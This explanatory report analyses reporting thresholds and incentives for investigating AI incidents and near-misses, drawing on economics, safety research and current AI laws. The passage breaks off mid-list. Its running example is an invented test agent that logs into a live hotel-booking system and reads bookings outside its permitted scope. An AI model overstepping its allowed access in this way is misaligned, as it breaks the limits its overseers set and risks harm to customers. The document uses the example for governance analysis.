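# Incentives and reporting thresholds for investigating AI incidents and near-misses

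## What counts as an incident, a near-miss and an investigation

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because a safeguard worked late. Companies that build AI systems get more alerts and complaints than their staff can examine closely, so they must choose which ones to investigate. Governments have also begun to require reports of the most serious events. These rules usually set a reporting threshold, a level of harm, cost or loss above which a company must report or investigate. The threshold can influence which events the company chooses to investigate, so a failure that happened to do no damage may go unexplained.

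Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, on a copy of a customer's hotel-booking system. The agent's instructions confine it to the copy, but a settings file gives the address of the live system instead. The agent logs in there, reads eleven bookings and finishes without changing anything. A monitor flags the unfamiliar address overnight. In the morning an engineer takes four minutes to correct the address and confirms that no guest or hotel noticed. The engineer can close the ticket, or the team can spend several days finding out why a test agent had a password that worked on a live system.

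### From the alert to the report

The monitor detected the event by flagging it, and the engineer spent the morning on triage, a quick first judgement of how serious an alert is and what to do about it. If the team continues, the next step is investigation, in which it reconstructs the event and looks for the root cause, an underlying condition that would let the same kind of event happen again if left uncorrected. Correction means removing that condition, perhaps by changing how the company issues passwords to agents, which is a bigger job than editing one line. Finally, the company may report the event to someone outside, such as a regulator. These steps don't always happen in this order. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim (2026) suggest in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a phased reporting duty may be appropriate, in which the company sends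 a short notice soon after discovery and adds its findings later.

Someone can set a threshold at any of these steps, and the early ones are easy to overlook. Engineers choose how unusual an event must be before the monitor raises an alert. Staff also have their own thresholds for reporting what they see. In *Barriers to Safety Event Reporting*, a survey completed by 363 employees of a hospital radiology department, the obstacle to speaking up that respondents named most often, at 69%, was a high reporting threshold. Personal thresholds matter for AI too, because automated monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

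At triage, a small organisation can read every report. *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* describes a cancer centre where a committee reads all staff reports and decides which ones need a deeper review. A company with too many alerts to read will sort them by a severity score. Later, a manager may fund fixes only for faults above a certain rank. An event screened out at an early step is never assessed against the legal threshold at the end, and a very large share of events can be lost this way. *Incident Reporting*, a 2001 review of hospital practice by Wald and Shojania, cites research suggesting that only 1.5% of adverse events on medical services led to an incident report.

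A legal reporting threshold often becomes the company's threshold for investigation too, even where no one intended that. A duty to report comes with a deadline and a person who must answer for missing it, while investigating a harmless event out of curiosity comes with neither. Once the company's lawyers decide that the booking-system event is not reportable, the engineer has lost the best argument for spending a week investigating it.

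According to Wald and Shojania, the body that accredits American hospitals uses one term, "sentinel event", both for what it collects in a national database and for what hospitals must examine for root causes. The definition covers death, serious injury "or the risk thereof", so it formally includes near-misses. But patients died in 76% of the 1,152 events the database received over six years, and Wald and Shojania found no near-misses in it. Companies can also adopt the narrowest reading of a rule. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of US data-breach laws, which found that where a state exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. This evidence is indirect, since neither example concerns an AI developer and the second covers only reporting, but both are consistent with organizations reading reporting rules narrowly.

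### Hazard, near-miss and harm event

Wei and Heim divide an incident's life cycle into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system. It becomes a situation when the system is in an outside environment where that condition matters. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that did. They call hazards and situations "issues" and reserve "incident" for near-misses and harm events.

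In the booking case, the hazard is that test agents hold passwords that work on live systems. The situation begins when an agent starts work with the wrong address in its settings. The login is the near-miss. There would have been a harm event if the agent had then cancelled a few hundred reservations. The agent also broke a limit, because it had been told to work only on the copy, so the event counts as an incident even for someone who would otherwise exclude harmless events. Many people would exclude them, and Sidhu and colleagues found that policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, mostly require actual harm, whereas the public AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm".

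Wald and Shojania make a distinction that is also useful at triage, between errors that somebody caught and errors that were harmless only by luck. If a pharmacist intercepts a penicillin order for an allergic patient, a safeguard has worked, and they call the event a "near miss". If the patient takes a related drug and happens not to react, they call it a "no harm event". This report uses "near miss" for both. The booking agent's case was luck, because its task only required reading and nothing in the story would have stopped it from writing. Had the live system refused an attempted change, the team would at least have learned that one safeguard worked.

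### Four kinds of threshold

Rules and company policies set their thresholds in different units. The legal examples below come from Sidhu and colleagues' survey of definitions, and the other two are invented.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Does the booking case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death or serious harm to health (EU AI Act) | No |
| Money lost | $1 billion in damage (an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act) | No |
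| Cost of response | More than 40 staff-hours to contain and repair | No, it took four minutes |
| Type of event | Any login by a test agent to a live system | Yes |

A trigger is any condition that starts a duty to report or investigate. The last row is a trigger but not strictly a threshold, because it doesn't measure an amount.

Everyone agrees that harm and money matter, but both depend on luck, and a company may not know the total for weeks. A threshold based on the cost of response is partly circular, because a team that patches the symptom and moves on spends almost nothing, which keeps the event below the line that would have required a closer look. A list of event types avoids these problems, since an engineer can recognise a listed event on the first morning, whatever the damage. But someone must have thought of the type beforehand, and a loosely worded list will include many trivial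 events. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can swamp the system with reports of doubtful value.

Older reporting systems varied in which events they covered. Barach and Small compared twelve of them in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000). A US Navy and Marines system covered all crashes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation, covered everything except accidents, so its threshold excluded the most serious events rather than minor ones.

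### Why near-misses carry information

One argument for investigating near-misses is that they are more common than accidents, so an organisation can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. Another is that they may have the same causes as accidents. Barach and Small assert that the same patterns of failure precede both, and that the outcome depends only on whether some recovery takes place. Near-misses are also easier to investigate, according to Wald and Shojania, because staff feel less guilt, there is little legal risk, and hindsight distorts the inquiry less.

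Wei and Heim cite a hospital study as finding that less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016), the original study, gives different figures for the last two categories. It counted 1,290 reports from 362,090 MRI scans at one academic hospital between 2006 and 2012. About 75% of the reports involved no harm and 23.9% involved temporary or minor harm. Eight involved permanent or major harm and two involved a death, together less than 1% of reports.

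The broad picture still holds after the correction, but an error that causes no harm is not necessarily a near-miss. Applied Radiology's *Improving quality*, a summary of the same study, gives examples from the largest category of reports, errors in ordering tests. They include a scan planned for the wrong time and a failure to ask in advance whether the patient had metal in the body, which is dangerous next to a very strong magnet. A count of harmless reports does not distinguish between these errors.

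Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. The relevant chapter of their source, by Wald and Shojania, gives a range of 3 to 300 for near-misses and lucky escapes together, which is too wide to be much use for planning. The chapter cites Barach and Small, who take the range from earlier publications and add no count of their own. The proportion can even reverse depending on what staff choose to report. Among 7,287 reports in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, 75% concerned injuries to patients and 25% near-misses.

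### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The idea that small events predict large ones goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major or lost-time injury. Safety managers have since drawn the 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle, and many took it to mean that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones proportionally.

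Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found the evidence behind the triangle poor. The underlying records have disappeared. In the first edition, all 330 accidents "have the same cause". In the second they are similar, and by the third they also involve the same person. Heinrich never explained these changes. The fourth edition mentions a study of over 5,000 cases. At the stated ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents without injury, which companies of the time hardly ever recorded. People have also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted an injury as "major" if it was reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, so the 1 in 330 is usually far less serious than a death.

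Manuele's larger objection, based on experience of incident investigations, is that many severe accidents are singular events with several interacting causes, and that similar cases rarely appear in the records of everyday mishaps. Insurance data are consistent with this. American workers' compensation claims became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but the number of claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as the number under $2,000. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* adds that the US rate of recordable injuries dropped from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours between 1993 and 2016, while the 5,190 worker deaths in 2016 were the most in eight years. That comparison is loose because the injury figure is a rate, while the death figure is a raw count compared over a shorter period.

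These figures are evidence against the belief that fewer small accidents bring proportionally fewer large ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, distinguish that belief from the claim that near-misses and accidents share causes. The figures are weaker evidence against this second claim, because companies may have fixed the causes of small injuries first. Wright argued in a thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, that earlier studies had confused severity, frequency and causation so badly that nobody had properly tested the shared-cause claim.

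Later tests have supported it more. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed a stop signal and found the same patterns of causes in the accidents and the near-misses. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents at an American mine can predict deaths there in a later year.

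The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Dutch study looked at one kind of event, trains passing a stop signal, some of which ended in an accident. The critics' examples mix different kinds of events, and counting cut fingers reveals little about the risk of an explosion. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a powerful source of energy is present, such as heavy moving equipment. The sensible reading is that a near-miss is informative when a small change in circumstances would have turned it into serious harm. The booking agent's login meets that test, but a chatbot's garbled table probably doesn't. It is still a guess whether the railway result applies to AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near-misses, so there is little data to test it.

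Heinrich's distinction between cause, accident and injury has aged better than his triangle. In an early paper, *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he insisted that the three are separate, and that data on the severity and cost of injuries help insurers set prices but are of little use for prevention. A threshold based on harm or money sorts events by the injury, even though an investigator wants to know about the cause.

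### How much investigation is enough

A company still need not investigate everything. In 2001, Wald and Shojania knew of no study showing that incident reporting had improved outcomes for patients, and investigating a ticket takes time from other safety work. Surfing Complexity's *You're missing your near misses*, a blog post on software reliability, notes that technology companies give an event attention in proportion to its impact. Near-misses have no impact, so they get almost no attention. Yet there are far too many of them to treat each one like a major outage, so someone has to judge which ones the company could learn from.

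Under-investigation means investigating less than would be worthwhile when harm to everyone is counted, including the developer, customers and strangers. A further step of investigation is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost.

The booking case can be worked through with invented numbers. If the password problem is left alone, there is a 1% chance that it will lead to $2 million of damage, of which $200,000 would fall on the developer. Trying to find and fix the cause would cost $8,000 and have a 50% chance of success. The expected saving to everyone is 1% × $2 million × 0.5, or $10,000, so the work is worth doing. The developer's share of that saving is only $1,000, so if the engineer closes the ticket, the company saves money but under-investigates. If the chance of damage were 0.1%, the expected saving to everyone would be $1,000, less than the $8,000 cost,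 and closing the ticket would be correct. It would still be correct if the damage later occurred, because the standard applies to what the team could reasonably have known that morning.

Nobody knows the 1% figure while the ticket is open, but an hour spent checking how many other agents hold live passwords would narrow it down a good deal and cost far less than $8,000. A team rarely has to choose between several days of work and none, and it can stop as soon as another hour no longer looks worth the cost.

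## When investigating pays for the developer

In the hotel-booking example, the developer under-investigated only because it would bear a small share of the damage. Developers often have a second reason to under-investigate, which is that knowing about a fault can hurt them. A claimant's lawyers may ask who knew what and when, a launch may be delayed, and the findings may reach a journalist.

### The developer's calculation and society's

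The decision depends on seven quantities. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value (money in $ million) |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of investigating | 0.3 |
| p | Chance that the investigation finds a fault | 20% |
| q | Chance that the fault, left alone, causes harm | 5% |
| H | Size of that harm | 200 |
| s | Share of the harm that the developer bears | 20% |
| f | Cost of the fix | 1 |
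| K | Extra exposure from knowing of the fault (lawsuits, delay, publicity) | 2 |

A fault that the team finds and fixes would otherwise have caused expected harm of qH, and sqH of that would have fallen on the developer through compensation, refunds and lost business. From its own share the developer subtracts the fix and the exposure. It gets this benefit only if there was a fault to find, so it multiplies the result by p and compares it with the cost of looking:

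- The developer gains if p(sqH − f − K) > c.
- Society gains if p(qH − f) > c.

K is missing from society's condition because it counts as a transfer, meaning that someone else receives whatever the developer loses. This is roughly true of compensation, but lawyers' hours and product delays are real costs to society, so it's worth checking whether the answer depends on treating K as a transfer.

With the invented values, in millions of dollars, the expected harm is 10 and the developer's share of it is 2. Society gains 0.2 × (10 − 1) − 0.3 = 1.5 from the investigation, but the developer loses 0.5, because 0.2 × (2 − 1 − 2) − 0.3 = −0.5. If all of K were a real cost, society would still gain 1.1.

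This developer would refuse to investigate even if somebody else paid for the investigation. With c at zero, it would still lose 0.2, because the fix and the exposure together cost more than its share of the harm.

If a law shields the developer from every consequence of knowing, K is zero and the developer's result improves to 0.2 × (2 − 1) − 0.3 = −0.1. This is still a loss, so legal protection alone is not enough to justify the investigation. The developer would now investigate if doing so cost less than 0.2. To justify a cost of 0.3, it would have to bear at least 25% of the harm, or at least 45% with K at its original value of 2.

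Below a share of 10%, the developer would have no financial reason to fix the fault even after finding it, because the fix costs 1 and would save the developer less than that. The developer would then have a record of a known danger it had chosen not to fix, and a company that foresees this has a good reason not to investigate.

The result also depends on q, which is usually the value people know least about. With the other values unchanged, society gains from investigating when q is above 1.25%, but the developer gains only when q is above 11.25%. For most of the rare, severe failures that a developer worries about, q could plausibly fall between those two figures.

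### A duty to report an established loss

A reporting rule adds to the cost of investigating. Suppose the law requires a company to report an event once it has established that the event caused a loss above some threshold. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that investigating will establish such a loss, since an apparent near-miss can turn out to have done damage. For example, tracing the booking agent's password might reveal that an earlier agent had used it to cancel several hundred reservations. If reporting would cost the developer 5 in legal work, publicity and lost customers, the expected cost of reporting is 0.5, which doubles the developer's loss from investigating to 1.0.

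| Invented case | Developer's result | Society's result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure K = 2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| No exposure, K = 0 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| K = 2, plus the duty to report | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| K = 2, no duty, developer bears all the harm | +1.1 | +1.5 |

Society's column also counts the 5 as a transfer, and leaves out anything a regulator or another company would learn from the report. This omission matters because that learning is the purpose of the reporting duty. The duty makes each completed investigation more useful to outsiders, but it also makes the developer less willing to start one.

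A reporting duty deters investigation when it depends on something that only an investigation would reveal. If the law instead required a report of any login by a test agent to a live system, the company would owe the report whether or not it looked further, so the cost of reporting would not affect its decision to investigate. The same is true of a loss that would come to light anyway, for instance because the hotel's guests arrive and find no room. The 10% should therefore count only losses that would have stayed hidden without the investigation, and for many visible failures it will be close to zero.

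### Why a duty to disclose can discourage finding out

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The fullest treatment is Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). In their model, each firm sells a product whose expected harm it doesn't know but can pay to discover. Buyers know the average risk of such products, but not the risk of a particular one or whether a firm that discloses nothing has investigated. At first, firms in the model aren't liable for injuries, but they still care about risk because people pay less for a product that may hurt them.

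Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that investigates must publish what it finds. It still benefits from investigating, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers become only somewhat suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, because many such firms never investigated and so aren't hiding bad results.

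Polinsky and Shavell prove that a firm gains more from investigating when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can hide a bad result. Staying ignorant is also less profitable, because buyers suspect a firm that hasn't investigated of hiding something. Under mandatory disclosure, they assume that a silent firm doesn't know.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and profit is (10 − harm)²/4, which follows from a straight-line demand curve.

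- **Mandatory disclosure.** A firm that looks earns 25 or 9, which averages 17. A firm that doesn't look earns 16, because buyers assume a harm of 2. Looking is worth 1.
- **Voluntary disclosure, when half of all firms look.** Two-thirds of the silent firms never looked and one-third found a harm of 4, so buyers expect a harm of 2.67 from a silent firm, which earns 13.4. A firm that looks has an even chance of earning 25 instead. Looking is worth 5.8.

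On Polinsky and Shavell's measure, the information is worth 2 to society. Under the mandatory rule, a firm won't spend more than 1 to get it, so too few firms look. Under the voluntary rule, firms will spend up to 5.8, more than the information is worth to society, and then hide half of what they find. Because neither rule gives firms the right incentive to investigate, Polinsky and Shavell's main conclusion is that either can leave society better off. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

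Other models reach different conclusions about disclosure. An earlier one by Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favours mandatory disclosure for sellers, because sellers who are free to stay silent have too much reason to acquire information. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, the better policy depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability for a consumer's harm. This theory therefore doesn't support a general case against reporting duties. It does show that a duty to disclose can reduce what a firm gains from investigating, and regulators should expect some of that effect.

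Polinsky and Shavell's results stay the same if firms pay only for harm caused by carelessness, because firms take the required care and never pay. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all harm regardless of care, the two disclosure rules become equivalent. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they stop caring about the risk, and a firm gains nothing by hiding it. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, a developer that bears all the harm investigates even with K at 2.

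According to Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, strict liability also has problems. A seller may secretly test too much, so it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

### How far the theory fits an AI developer

The largest difference between Polinsky and Shavell's model and an AI incident is that nobody in the model fixes the product. Information changes only prices and purchases. An AI developer investigates mainly to remove the fault, and it gets that benefit (sqH in the calculation) under any disclosure rule. The model therefore probably overstates how much disclosure rules discourage investigation when a failure would badly hurt the developer itself. It fits better when most of the harm would fall on others.

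The model also assumes that the state can discover, at least sometimes, what a firm knows. Otherwise, a firm under a mandatory rule could investigate and then withhold bad results. For AI, whether the state can do this depends on what records an investigation leaves. One with tickets and meeting notes is easier to uncover than a conversation between two engineers, so a company worried about discovery has a reason to investigate informally as well as rarely.

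Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also require them to disclose everything. Mandatory disclosure discourages investigation only because regulators don't have that control. In practice they require a few specific tests. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A duty to investigate AI incidents would have the same weakness, because it is easier for an official to check that an inquiry took place than to check that it was any good.

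### Lessons that rivals get for free

Polinsky and Shavell simplified their model by assuming that each firm sells a different product, so that one firm's findings would not affect another. But AI developers build similar systems, connect them to the same software and often make the same mistakes, so one company's findings can protect another company's customers.

A safety lesson is a public good because one company can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to charge for once it is public. Suppose three rivals have the same fault as the developer in the invented case, with the same expected harm. If the developer publishes what it finds, each rival can spend 1 on a fix and prevent expected harm of 10. The gain to society rises from 1.5 to 6.9. The developer's own result doesn't improve, and it may get worse if the rivals use the findings to win its customers.

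*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls the sharing of incidents "a classic collective action problem". A developer that shares its failures damages its reputation, especially if it can't trust its competitors to share theirs. The argument is about sharing, but it also applies to investigating, because a company that expects a rival to investigate can wait for the rival's findings.

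Companies could share the cost of an investigation. With K at zero, each of the four firms expects to save 0.2 from knowing about the fault, which is too little to cover an investigation costing 0.3. Together they would save 0.8, so if each paid 0.075, all four would gain from an investigation that none would do alone. But with K at 2, no firm would want to take part, because each expects to lose 0.2 from learning about the fault even if the investigation costs it nothing. Sharing costs and protecting what companies find are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

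### Recent models of reporting mandates

Two papers from 2026 model reporting mandates directly. One of them, *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026), studies banks that could catch more money laundering by pooling their warning signs. In the model, each bank pays for its own checks and annoys its customers with delays and frozen accounts, but all the banks share the benefit of catching criminals, so they under-report. Banks also put less effort into detection the more their customers dislike being monitored, which is the part of the model closest to under-investigation.

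The paper's title overstates what it proves. When competition is intense enough, voluntary sharing without incentives leaves society worse off than no sharing, because banks send distorted signals and still pay the costs. For mandatory sharing, the paper proves only that it does worse than a well-designed incentive scheme. In a simulation on 1.4 million synthetic transactions, mandatory sharing did only slightly better than no sharing, reaching 56% of the best possible outcome compared with 54%. A scheme that credits banks later for the accuracy of their warnings reached 87%.

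That scheme would be hard to copy for AI near-misses because it rewards verified outcomes. An investigation eventually confirms whether a payment was criminal, but usually nobody learns whether a harmless login would otherwise have ended in disaster.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, are more favourable to reporting. They model a company that sells an AI system and a customer that uses it. The seller decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and a reporting duty raises that spending in proportion to ρ × μ, where ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form and μ is what the regulator's response then costs the seller. The duty therefore has almost no effect on spending when ρ is tiny.

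In the worked example, the probability of harm depends heavily on how many incidents reach the regulator. The example starts with a customer strongly tied to one supplier and a 0.37 probability of harm. If μ is 0.4, an invented value, that probability falls to 0.19 when half of incidents reach the regulator, but only to 0.34 when a tenth do.

Burnat and Davidson present such results as hypotheses, and they take ρ as given. A real developer can lower ρ, because an event that nobody has investigated may never reach the regulator in usable form, or at all. So we can't tell from their model whether a reporting duty discourages investigation. The two papers are compatible on this point, because a reporting duty makes companies safer to the extent that reports arrive, and companies have some control over whether there is anything to report.

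### What pushes a developer to investigate anyway

Companies investigate failures that no law requires them to explain, so the calculation must be missing some benefits. In the invented case, a benefit that comes from investigating, regardless of the findings, has to be worth more than 0.5 to change the developer's decision, or more than 1.0 with the duty to report.

The most common benefit of investigating is stopping repeated failures. An error that returns every week takes up staff time and leads to refunds. Its recurrence also suggests that there is a fault to find, which raises p. When K is zero, raising p from 20% to 50% turns the developer's loss of 0.1 into a gain of 0.2. When K is 2, the same increase in p raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.8, so a developer that fears exposure has less reason to investigate as it becomes surer that something is wrong. The prospect of stopping repeated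 failures also gives developers little reason to investigate rare, severe faults, which may cause one harmless incident and then not recur for a year.

Customers can demand an explanation, particularly large ones with contracts to renew, but their demands matter more if they can leave. In Burnat and Davidson's example, when switching supplier becomes much harder, the customer's monitoring effort falls from 0.10 to 0.03 and the probability of harm rises from 0.27 to 0.37. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is believable. A hotel group that has built its booking process around one company's agent can complain, but it can't easily switch to another.

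Insurers have an interest in knowing what causes incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, but it also recognises that fear of liability can keep findings hidden. An AI underwriting company led the work and has a commercial interest in insurance being the solution. By the paper's own account, insurers so far put little pressure on developers to investigate. Most insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced and falls under policies written for other risks, and an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't ask about its causes. Insurance also lowers s unless premiums depend on the developer's conduct. Requiring a report before settlement wouldn't cover near-misses either, because they produce no claim.

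Staff can make a developer more or less likely to investigate. Engineers often want to know why something broke, and some will resent an order to close the ticket. They may also leak what they know. Fear of leaks makes Lee's seller test less, but it could also make a developer investigate a fault that its staff already know about, since a leak would reveal both the fault and any decision to ignore it.

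Discovery by outsiders is potentially the strongest of these pressures, because it makes part of K unavoidable. Suppose outsiders would find half of the faults that the developer doesn't look for, and each such discovery would cost the developer 5, compared with 2 if it had found the fault itself. Not investigating then has an expected cost of 2.5 whenever a fault exists, so the developer breaks even on investigating, where before it lost 0.5. If outsiders would find only a tenth of the faults, the developer still does better by not investigating.

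Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems first. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a dataset from the research organisation Transluce that moved the earliest known agent activity in the record from May to March, and possibly back to November 2025, two months before any incident that a developer had disclosed. This one dataset doesn't show what share of faults outsiders catch, which a developer would need to know.

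### Train accidents and the damage limit

If companies respond to a reporting threshold, the effect should be visible in the records. Recorded losses might look too small, or unusually many events might fall just below the threshold. The best data come from railways. American railroads must report train accidents that cause more than a set amount of damage to their track and equipment, which was $5,200 in 1987.

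For GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), US congressional auditors compared five railroads' files with the companies' reports to the government. They reviewed 532 unreported accidents and found that the railroads should have reported 52 of them. For 171 accidents whose damage the auditors could check, the railroads had reported $6.8 million in damage, but the correct total was $10.3 million. On two Union Pacific divisions, 40 of the 91 reportable accidents were missing from the government's data.

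This happened because safety offices at three railroads used the first damage estimate made at the scene, although the repair shops usually had a better one within a day or two. A fourth railroad, the Chicago and North Western, waited for the repair shops. The auditors checked 20 of its unreported accidents and found that none had met the requirement for reporting. Its damage figures were only 4% too low. If it had relied on first estimates, it might have failed to report six accidents.

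The railroads also underreported the workdays lost to injuries, listing 2,176 for 156 injuries when the true number was 8,023. The government counted an injury as severe if it caused at least ten lost workdays, and it used the number of severe injuries to decide how many inspectors it needed. Of 180 injuries at three of the railroads, 51 were severe according to the government's data and 90 according to the companies' own records.

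The audit is good evidence that first estimates can be far too low and that a company can leave them uncorrected, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a low number to stay below the reporting threshold. GAO blamed weak procedures, and its figures don't show whether the low estimates were careless or deliberate. The railroads investigated every accident, so the audit measured under-reporting, not under-investigation. Still, the safety offices didn't collect a number that their own company already had, and in 52 cases that number would have made the accident reportable. A developer that never asks its billing team what an outage cost its customers would be doing something similar.

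The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics also acknowledges errors in the reporting of minor train accidents very close to the threshold. Deliberate misreporting would be expected there, but innocent mistakes are also most likely to matter there, because a $300 error doesn't change whether an accident that did $50,000 of damage must be reported.

### What counts towards the damage limit

American pipeline operators report releases of gas or hazardous liquid that cause more than a set amount of property damage. If the cost of investigating a release counts towards that amount, a careful investigation can make the release reportable. *Pipeline Safety*, a 2025 rule from the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, partly fixes this by excluding certain indirect costs of investigation and repair from the damage total.

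The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the same rule's revised threshold and definition would leave the public and the regulator with less safety data, according to a follow-up notice in the Federal Register (2026). Both sides may be right, because removing investigation costs from the total takes away a reason not to investigate but also lets some events fall below the reporting threshold. Neither the rule nor the notice measures how operators behaved before or after the change, so the size of either effect is unknown.

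### Health-data breaches and the 500-person line

American health organisations report data breaches to a federal regulator, the Office for Civil Rights, which sorts them by whether they affected at least 500 people. Organisations must report smaller breaches too, so the threshold mostly determines how much attention a breach gets.

In this case the 500-person threshold influenced which breaches the regulator itself investigated. According to National Law Review's *Smaller HIPAA Breaches To Get More Attention by Office for Civil Rights* (2016), the office had concentrated on larger breaches since the rule took effect, then announced that it would investigate the root causes of smaller ones more widely. The announcement, in *OCR announces initiative to more widely investigate breaches affecting fewer than 500* (2016), added that regional offices might also consider an organisation's lack of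 small-breach reports when comparing it with similar organisations. A lack of reports might mean that an organisation is unusually safe or that it isn't looking for breaches.

*To Report or Not Report Health Care Data Breaches* (2020), a survey of 123 privacy officers, shows how much judgement goes into reporting. Of three hypothetical cases, 91.9% of the officers would have reported a ransomware attack on 750 electronic records, 73.2% a break-in that exposed 450 paper records, and only 39% a case with few details.

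The survey doesn't show whether the 500-person line caused the difference between the last two figures. One case was below the line and the other above it, but the cases also differed in the type of crime and the type of record, and the answer choices emphasised the benefits of reporting in one case and the drawbacks in the other.

American rules tell an organisation to presume that a breach harmed patients unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that someone compromised the data, so an organisation that doesn't investigate has to report. Yet in the vague case, where officers had little information, most said they wouldn't report. Those with a specialist privacy qualification were even less likely to report, with a predicted probability of 12.7%, against 42.7% for the others. The officers may have judged correctly that the case wasn't a breach, and the survey had no question about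 their reasons. But the result suggests that a presumption in favour of reporting may not be enough to stop people from treating missing information as a reason not to report.

### What nobody has measured

Under-reporting is well documented. Besides the railway audit, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Under-investigation is much harder to detect, because a company that never investigated has no withheld findings for an auditor to discover.

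There appears to be no published study of whether events cluster just below the railway or pipeline damage limits or the 500-person line. The railway and pipeline records would be difficult to use for this because damage below the limit doesn't by itself require a report, so the public data could show only a shortage of events just above it. The health-data records are more promising because they include breaches on both sides of the 500-person line. But a cluster at 490 people could mean that organisations understated the number, stopped counting early, or acted quickly enough to keep the breach small. Only stopping early is under-investigation, and a regulator would want organisations to act quickly.

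No such study seems to exist for AI developers either. The public record can't substitute for one, because it consists largely of what developers chose to publish. Nearly every incident examined in *Deviant Machines* appears to fall outside California's definition of a reportable event, so even full compliance with that law would have added little to the record. To detect under-investigation, a researcher would need developers' internal tickets, including those staff closed within minutes, and would have to compare the hours spent on similar events just above and just below a reporting threshold. If developers spent far fewer hours on the events just below it, even though those looked equally dangerous, that would be good evidence that they were investigating less, and so learning less, because they didn't have to report.

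## What current AI rules make reportable, and what falls below the line

Most AI failures fall far below the legal reporting thresholds. As of December 2026, California's rule is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. The EU has one reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Three federal agencies have published voluntary guidance on such events.

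| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Deadline | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Yes, for three of the four kinds of incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Yes | "Without undue delay" | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
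| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Depends on the start date for high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, with the same exception |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

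The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
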